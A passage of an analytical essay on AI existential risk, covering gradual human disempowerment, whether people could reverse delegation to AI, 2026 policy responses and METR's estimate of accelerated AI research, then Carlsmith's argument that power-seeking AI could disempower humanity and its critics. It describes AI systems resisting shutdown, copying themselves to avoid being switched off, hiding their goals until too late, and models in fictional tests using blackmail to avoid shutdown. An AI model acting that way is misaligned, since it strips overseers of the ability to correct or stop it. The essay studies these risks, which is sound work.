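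Q_cat is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and Q_cat is 80 per cent, it contributes 2 percentage points of existential risk. If gradual disempowerment adds another 3, the total is 5 per cent. A government that prepares only for disasters is then ignoring more than half of that risk.

All these figures are invented, because nobody knows how to measure H. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their scale has no calibration or threshold and doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. If one person commanded all the machines and everyone else obeyed, H might be close to 1, because a human would be in charge, or close to 0, because nearly all people would be powerless.

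It is also unclear what people need to control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Train passengers choose where to go without driving the train. On this view, H needn't fall when machines act unsupervised, as long as people can still change the outcomes they care about.

### What could close the way back

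The competition that pushes companies to automate also makes it expensive for any one of them to go back, but it doesn't prevent them all from going back together if a law requires it.

Lost skills are harder to restore through legislation. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that still has the legal authority and physical means to switch off a system, but can't do so because it has no other way to provide an essential service. They think we should ask whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, rather than whether they have the right to.

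People may never take back the decisions they have delegated if their chance of doing so falls quickly enough. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in the first decade. If that chance stays the same every decade, the probability that they will have succeeded is 65 per cent after a century and 96 per cent after three. If it instead halves every decade, as the people who remember how to do the work die, the probability that they will ever succeed is only about 19 per cent.

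So a loss becomes permanent if the chance of recovery shrinks fast enough. That chance doesn't always shrink. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for about fourteen centuries, until scholars deciphered them in the 1820s. But those scholars had plenty of time, and no competitor benefited from their ignorance.

The faster machines act, the less time people have to take back what they have delegated. Wiener's warning that criticism of a machine may come too late applies to parliaments as well as operators, since a law can be out of date by the time it passes.

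*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions may also come to see human deliberation as wasteful once AI systems can allocate resources. In its account, officials who make fewer decisions become worse at making them, which gives the institution another reason to bypass them. Meanwhile, urgent crises use up the money and experts that long-term planning needs. The AI systems keep following the objectives they were given, which reflect the values of the time when they were set. By the time people's values have changed, elections still take place but decide very little, and people no longer have the institutions they need to argue for new objectives.

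In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These numbers come from equations, not from observing any government, and the model assumes that such a point exists. Actual institutions have sometimes reversed course under pressure. Australia's government dropped Robodebt's income averaging when it faced a court case it expected to lose. It could do so because the country still had courts and lawyers who could understand the calculation.

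People might also fail to notice in time that they are losing control. Fujimoto and Benz warn that the decline may be too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority. They suggest tracking it over many years with the statistical methods that forecasters use, but researchers would first have to agree on what to measure.

### Jedlička: where are the protesters?

Jedlička thinks that the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of how people would respond. Both accounts include feedback, but only the kind that makes matters worse, as when unemployed people can't afford to oppose the companies that replaced them. Societies also have feedback that works like a thermostat, in which a change provokes a response that limits it. Jedlička argues that scenarios without such responses treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers.

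People act on what they believe is happening, so a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. In the same way, a widespread belief that machines are about to take control could change laws and investments before the machines could take it. Jedlička calls a break brought about this way a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, the supposed moment when AI surpasses humanity and transforms society. The changes in law and investment could then prevent the predicted disempowerment.

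Jedlička expects people to organise as well. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking Hollywood screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than their predecessors. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence. Psychologists have also found that people who feel somebody is taking away their freedom often try to restore it.

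AI will also spread unevenly, because the United States, China and the European Union have different laws, labour markets and political systems. A country that adopted AI late would still have people who knew how to run a power station or a ministry, and other countries could learn from them. The loss of these abilities would therefore be global and permanent only if nearly everybody lost them.

Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a government might crush a revolt and come out stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest began. He also warns that, because of survivorship bias, the many technological traps societies have escaped are poor evidence that they will escape the next one. A society that had not escaped wouldn't be here to discuss it. His paper doesn't specify when protest would be strong enough to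 change the outcome, so it adds possible futures without showing that the bad ones are unlikely.

### Whether resistance would come too late

The strongest objection to the idea that people could take back what they have delegated is that they are losing the leverage they would need to do it. Strikes and soldiers' refusals to shoot have little force once machines can do the job, however many people protest. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain any revolt, and he criticizes them for barely discussing the possibility of conflict.

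Sahoo similarly argues that as people delegate more, they lose the expertise and standing they need for audits and appeals, so these forms of peaceful opposition are least useful when they are most needed.

This reply succeeds only if people lose their leverage before they become alarmed. Suppose, with invented figures, that machines take over 4 per cent of essential work each year, and that a general strike stops being effective once they do 70 per cent of it. Workers could then strike effectively for the first seventeen and a half years. If a movement takes ten years to build, people must start building it within the first seven and a half. If machines take over the work twice as fast, a strike stops being effective in less than nine years, and even a movement begun on the first day would be too late.

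Jedlička's most useful idea is that people can become alarmed before they are harmed. Many people who still have jobs are already worried about losing them. But worry only helps if it leads to action, which it has done in some past cases and not in others.

### Three technologies people restricted, and one they could not

In the Swing Riots of 1830, farm labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale for many years. Labour was cheap, so many farmers gained little from the machines and were glad of an excuse not to replace them. The textile workers had less success against employers who profited more from machinery.

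The most complete success was the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to the phase-out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations eventually joined. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so they gained little by staying out. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, though recovery over Antarctica will probably take until the 2060s.

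Fossil fuels are the obvious example of people failing to give up something they rely on. Governments signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from these fuels have since risen by more than half. Coal, oil and gas still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

| Technology | Who had to change | What could replace it | Pressure from rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
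| Threshing machines in southern England | individual farmers | labourers who still knew how to thresh by hand | weak | return delayed |
| Dutch voting machines | one government | pencil and paper | none | abandoned |
| CFCs | a few manufacturers, then every government | new chemicals | limited by trade rules | almost eliminated |
| Fossil fuels | billions of users | alternatives that were expensive until recently | strong | still dominant |

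In the successful cases, there was a usable substitute and somebody who could adopt it without losing to a rival. Public anger helped, but it doesn't seem to be enough, since there has been plenty of anger about climate change too. Entrenched choices can also be changed when everyone switches together. In 1886 the railways of the American South agreed on a date and moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track within about two days, even though Jedlička uses railway gauges, the distances between the rails, as an example of an early decision that becomes hard to change.

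The history of fossil fuels weakens both sides of the argument about resistance. People have protested, voted and negotiated against these fuels for decades, so Jedlička is right that societies don't passively accept a danger. But progress was slow, even though those people still had their jobs, their votes and the relevant skills. Competition and dependence can evidently delay a reversal for a long time even when nobody has lost any leverage. The delay can end, as it did when Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, but the carbon dioxide will warm the planet for centuries.

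More than any of these technologies, AI can leave people without the skills to replace it. Chemists could invent a replacement for CFCs after they discovered the danger, but the replacement for a machine that makes decisions is usually a person who can make them, and people lose that ability if they don't practise. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives before a crisis. The Dutch could go back to voting with pencils because counting paper ballots takes almost no training, but it would be much harder to go back to human air traffic controllers after thirty years without any.

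### The political response in 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

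This supports Jedlička's argument, which depends on this kind of early alarm. It doesn't show how much people would give up for human control, since answering a pollster requires no sacrifice. Respondents also lack an obvious way to act on their opinion. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent said that neither could be trusted to do a good job.

Competition is already making it harder to slow AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even the leaders of companies developing the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Slightly under half of the adults polled thought it highly important for the government to compete with China.

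Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may find problems that nobody would otherwise notice, but a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

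On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The word "always" addresses permanence more directly than most political statements do. But keeping that promise would require paying for the kind of standby skills that Bainbridge wanted plant operators to have.

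*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. It estimates that 62 per cent of the top 1,000 have not publicly acknowledged any risk from AI. Almost none mentioned competitive pressure to neglect safety or the concentration of power in those who control AI, although experts consider both among the most severe risks. A company may manage a risk without announcing it, and the sample left out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed.

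Requiring companies to report what they do can change their behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that cut their emissions by about 8 per cent, relative to European competitors, after the law made them publish the figures. A similar rule could require companies to report which decisions they have handed to AI and whether their staff could still make them. The need for such a rule is growing as more companies use AI. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using it rose from 33 to 42 per cent between January and August 2026.

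### How fast the time is running out

Burnham also warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The best evidence on this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and model performance.

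Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

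If a parliament takes three years to pass a law, Anthropic's models, advancing at 1.9 times their old pace, would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in 5.7 years. At 1.4 times the old pace, they would make 4.2 years' worth. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this mismatch doesn't prove safeguards are inadequate, because an existing rule may already cover what a new model can do. For instance, a law that requires an officer's consent before a weapon fires would still apply when the weapon improves, but a rule that lists particular dangerous abilities would probably go out of date.

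METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, not how quickly people hand over decisions. A hospital may take years to adopt a model that a laboratory improved in a month. The acceleration therefore doesn't mean that people have half as long to act as they thought, but it does make it riskier to plan as if they had decades.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave citizens and legislators unable to check much of the evidence they would need to decide whether to slow down.

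Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that the company had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current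 ones.

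## How the philosophical fears compare with the formal arguments for AI catastrophe

In Butler's letter, Forster's story and the theory of gradual disempowerment, people lose control to machines that never try to take it, whereas the best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe is about machines that seek control. Defenders of that argument usually present it as a list of premises, so that critics can say which one they reject, and some assign a probability to each premise. Anders might have objected to these probabilities, since he thought it degrading to ask a calculating machine about war.

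### The argument in six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether all of the following will come true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make plans, and understand what having power would let them do.
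2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems whose goals won't lead them to seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that will do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. People fail to correct the problem, and nearly all of humanity permanently loses power.
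6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. The argument doesn't apply to a thermostat, because it makes no plans, or to a program that plans moves in Go, because it represents nothing beyond the board. "Seeking power" means acting to gain or keep things that help with many goals, such as money, computers or influence over people. It doesn't require ambition or any other feeling.

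Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks it would make a mistake hard to correct. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but engineers could switch the system off. They would have a much bigger problem if it had copied itself to other computers to avoid shutdown.

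The premise about unintended goals draws on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to discover that it ought to win. Similarly, in Protagoras's myth, Prometheus could give humans technical skill without giving them justice.

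The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes people for often establishing this possibility and then treating hostile AI as likely. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) avoid that mistake. In their version of the argument, they conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, and they don't assign a probability.

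### Why power is useful for almost any goal

The premise about power-seeking rests mainly on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess could both use more computers, and neither can succeed if someone turns it off. Bostrom's list of these shared subgoals also includes becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and preventing changes to one's final goals.

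Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the agents only for hiding or for finding each other, but the agents learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This is a mild example of agents taking control of resources to reach another goal, and the researchers had done nothing to discourage it.

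Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turn the idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study simple worlds with finitely many states, where an agent's actions move it between states and a "reward function" assigns a number to each state. They measure the agent's power in a state by the best it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, and with nine states it can expect 9/10.

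Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. It maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only the final state matters. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. In 18 of these, the highest reward is in one of the three states the agent can reach by staying on, so for three-quarters of these reward functions the best policy is to avoid being switched off.

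The original theorems guaranteed only that this would hold for at least half. Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and proved the three-quarters figure for a small example. They added that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The theorems depend on these conditions:

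- The world has a finite number of states.
- The agent follows the best possible policy for its reward function.
- The options that one action leaves open include a copy of those another action leaves open, as the three final states include a copy of the single one.
- "Most" reward functions means most of the ways of redistributing the same rewards among the states, with each way counted equally.

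The last condition limits how far the theorems apply to real AI, because developers don't pick reward functions at random. A company that rewards its system for shutting down when asked has chosen one of the six distributions in which switching off is best. The theorems also cover only ideal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave the policies that real systems learn to future work. The theorems are still a reply to critics who thought that fear of power-seeking came only from imagining machines as human, because the proofs don't require a human-like drive.

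### Carlsmith's figures

In 2021, Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. The last column of the table sets the first two probabilities to 100 per cent.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | First two certain |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible systems | 65% | 100% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% |
| Unintended goals hard to avoid | 40% | 40% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 65% |
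| Failed correction | 40% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 10% |

The first two premises are much easier to believe in 2026 than in 2021, since companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But the 10 per cent only illustrates how the method works and isn't a forecast. Someone who learned in 2021 that such systems would arrive decades before 2070 should have changed the other figures too. They might have raised the third figure because there would be less time to solve the problem, or lowered it because the systems turned out to understand human instructions well.

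Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent in May 2022 but did not publish new figures for the separate premises. He had never put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he said his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

Dividing an argument into steps can also bias the result downward, because people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain and each added premise tends to lower the total. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought Carlsmith's 5 per cent was much too low. But a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, later used the same premises and arrived at 1 per cent. They put the chance that correction would fail at 5 per cent instead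 of Carlsmith's 40, and the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe at 40 per cent instead of 95.

The exercise is still useful because these disagreements show that the superforecasters differed from Carlsmith partly about how well people would respond to a dangerous machine, a question Bainbridge and Perrow studied.

### Would an intelligent machine question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need more of the general intelligence that people have. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal. General intelligence also lets people ask whether their goals are good, and sometimes change them. If the argument is about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis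 looks false, and if it is about instrumental intelligence, the machine may not be able to take over.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program of superhuman intelligence. Defenders of the argument expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. To do so, the program has to think about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not then also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

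Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program could consider that thought and reject it. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it considers whether to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its present goal, and intelligence would help it reach that conclusion.

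Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but thinks it can't be ruled out. He also points out that their truth might not save us, because morality might require our extinction. Müller and Cannon also accept that possibility.

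A simpler problem with the objection is that reflection would have to improve a machine's goals almost every time to remove the danger, and Müller and Cannon show only that it could improve them. Many intelligent people have thought hard about their aims and then done terrible things. Müller and Cannon themselves conclude that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

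An imaginary paperclip-maker with one goal that it would never revise is easy to reason about, but nobody knows whether real systems will be like that. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people who want different things, and its training may leave it with a jumble of aims that depend on the situation. Carlsmith's version of the argument allows for this because it doesn't assume that a system's goals are simple or constant. But the more varied and changeable a system's goals are, the harder it is to predict that they will give it a reason to seek power.

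### How much power would a machine pursue?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this gets the argument very far. He separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

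Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want some power, but few want it at great cost to others, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe needs to show that AI systems would seek power on the scale of ruling the world, and he thinks its defenders have mostly supported the weaker claim that these systems would want some power.

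Thorstad makes a similar point about goals. A machine that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would have an unintended goal, but no one would need to fear it. To be dangerous, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it outweighed everything else. He thinks the known examples of machines learning wrong goals are nowhere near that extreme, and many involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

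That answer shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, though it is weaker evidence about what a model would do when pursuing a task by itself. In the fictional tests that Kutasov and colleagues studied, models used blackmail to avoid being shut down, even though they could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong. But the same researchers greatly reduced the blackmail with training that gave ethical reasons, which supports Thorstad's view that developers don't have to write down human values as a crude formula.

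His third claim is also stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that *some* deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. Very few people try to become dictators, but there have still been many dictators. A company that releases millions of copies of a model has to worry about its rare behaviour as well as its typical behaviour.

Thorstad's criticism therefore works best against anyone who treats instrumental convergence as proof that capable AI will try to take over. It is weaker against an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, which already allows that the argument may be wrong. But even that estimate needs support, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish how much power a real system would pursue. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that evidence for one step on the way to extinction does not automatically support the other steps. For example,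 the hide-and-seek experiment showed that trained agents can learn to control useful objects, but it did not test whether people could stop them from controlling a country.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approach the subject from the opposite direction. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), they ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and describe four possibilities:

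- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Some powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A person therefore has to be very pessimistic about every story to think destruction is likely, but being fairly hopeful about each one still leaves a serious risk.

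Philosophers who feared technology have addressed every story about how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe. Floridi told the story in which barriers hold AI back, which has become less convincing as AI has improved. Butler wanted a ban, which competition between companies and countries makes difficult. Müller and Cannon give reasons to hope that AI will have good goals. The story about detection depends on people who can tell that a machine has gone wrong and still know how to stop it. Wiener and Bainbridge explained why such people may be missing when needed.

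Many of these philosophers also set a higher standard than survival. Butler's well-fed human livestock would survive, and so would the docile, drugged population that Jonas's imperative forbids a government to create.

### Malfunction or working too well

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives, and says it is typically competent. He compares it to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target rather than to a nuclear plant melting down. A trading program that loses money by misjudging a share price isn't misaligned, because it was pursuing the right goal badly.

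Whether misaligned AI counts as a malfunction depends on how the system got its goal. In an example of Russell's that Thorstad quotes, people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Its parts work and it follows its instructions, but it acts against its users' intentions and people's interests. It works too well, like the dam that kept the water at the ordered level and flooded the town.

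Thorstad also describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. During training, collecting keys and opening chests had occurred together. In a world full of keys, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. It did not do what its makers had trained it to do, so it failed by the standard of instructions as well, which makes this a malfunction. But no part had broken, and checking the hardware or running a second copy of the program would not have revealed a fault.

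The cancer machine needed a better instruction, whereas the key collector needed more varied training or a test that would reveal what it had learned. Either would be hard to correct if it were capable enough to resist. Radioactive contamination is also hard to clean up, as Carlsmith notes, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. Perrow noticed that most industrial accidents lack some condition needed for catastrophe. A machine that could plan might find a way to bring that condition about if its goal required it.

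### Where the philosophers stand on the premises

The table compares earlier positions with Carlsmith's premises. "Does without" lists the premises a position could drop and still give a reason for fear.

| Position | Supports | Denies or doubts | Does without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | incentives, failed correction | catastrophe, since people may be better off | unintended goals, power-seeking |
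| Heidegger | incentives | that better control is the remedy | feasible systems, unintended goals, power-seeking |
| Anders | failed correction | none | unintended goals, power-seeking |
| Jonas | failed correction, catastrophe | that machines have purposes of their own | power-seeking |
| Wiener | feasible systems, unintended goals, failed correction | none | power-seeking |
| Perrow, Bainbridge | failed correction | none | unintended goals, power-seeking |
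| Vallor, Rousse | failed correction | none | unintended goals, power-seeking |
| Floridi | none | feasible systems | not applicable |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | none | failed correction | not applicable |
| Kulveit and colleagues | incentives, failed correction, catastrophe | none | unintended goals, power-seeking |

Nearly all the thinkers in this table who fear machines support the premise about failed correction, and none of their arguments requires power-seeking. Carlsmith's emphasis is almost the reverse, since he writes that without power-seeking, it is much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct a problem before it became existential.

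The philosophers give several reasons why people might not stop a harmful machine. People may have lost the skill to notice the problem, as Bainbridge feared, or may be unable to imagine how bad it is, as Anders thought. They may depend on the machine too much to switch it off, or competitors may gain an advantage if they do. Carlsmith argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows. That limit is less reassuring if people keep giving such systems more power.

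In the formal argument, correction might fail even if people remained skilled, alert and united, because a capable machine could hide its goal until it was too late to stop it. Most of the philosophers give no such reason. Butler's argument didn't depend on this possibility, and Wiener came close to it in his discussion of clever slaves, but neither worked out when a machine would have a reason to resist.

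### What each side leaves out

The formal argument compares AI systems with what people intend or value, and treats those intentions and values as fixed. Mitelut and colleagues cast doubt on this by arguing that AI can change what its users want. Suppose that in 2030 a city's residents would refuse to let a machine choose their children's schools, but by 2040, after years of its advice, they are glad to let it. The machine behaves the same way in both years, but its behaviour is unintended in 2030 and what everybody wants in 2040. Judged by the formal argument's premises, the problem would have been solved, because the behaviour is no longer unintended.

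Carlsmith recognizes this kind of worry. He writes that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, as long as people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. But his figures cover only catastrophes that come from misaligned power-seeking, so they exclude cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people, as well as the case of the invented city's residents. To judge whether those residents had chosen freely, he would need an account of what good judgement requires and how people lose it, which Vallor and Rousse try to provide.

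The philosophers rarely say how likely their fears are to come true, and often don't say how the harm would come about. Wiener, Perrow and Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms in some detail. Heidegger does not, and it is hard to say what event would count as complete enframing, let alone how likely it is. A government deciding which dangers to spend a limited budget on can compare a 5 per cent risk with a 1 per cent risk, even if the figures are rough, but it can't compare either with Heidegger's unease about technology.

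Jonas needs a formal argument more than the other philosophers do, because his rule applies only to fears with serious grounds. An argument in six steps, each open to challenge, is one way to show such grounds. Vold and Harris are right that nobody can check estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe against past cases, because one has never happened. But people can check some of the steps, such as whether models learn the goals their developers intended.

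### Does risk research share the outlook it should question?

Some critics think that estimating the probability of human extinction is itself a symptom of the technological thinking that the philosophers feared. In a Cambridge thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) argues that research on existential risk turns the future into a "technological optimisation problem" or, in Heidegger's terms, one more thing to put in order and secure. Hecker says researchers imagine possible futures mainly by asking what technology will allow, and largely ignore the questions that Heidegger, Anders and the political theorist Hannah Arendt raised after the Second World War about technology, human value and human agency.

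Some of the research fits this description closely. Häggström recounts a passage in which Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only thing of value. A superintelligent AI with good morals would then aim to convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the AI converts nearly everything else. He presents this as a thought experiment, but it is a clear example of treating the whole universe as stock, in Heidegger's sense.

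Other work in the field fits the description poorly. Carlsmith's concerns are closer to Jonas's than to those of an engineer trying to optimize a system. He worries that the AI systems people build might themselves deserve moral concern, and that humanity isn't mature enough to make them. He also warns against entering a future that nobody has chosen with understanding.

The charge is also hard to escape in its broadest form. If trying to secure the future is a sign of enframing, the charge applies equally to a researcher who recommends never building a dangerous machine and one who wants to build it carefully. No finding could clear the field of the charge, and it can't be used to decide which researcher is right. Even if all of them see the world as Heidegger feared, their estimates could be correct, just as an engineer who thinks of a river only as a water level could correctly predict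 a flood.

Hecker's criticism is most useful when applied to the last of Carlsmith's premises, that a future in which humans have lost their power would be a catastrophe. Research on AI models can help settle whether they acquire unintended goals, but it can't settle this premise, which depends on what people think humanity's future is for. Carlsmith gave it his highest probability and wrote that he hadn't thought about it very much.
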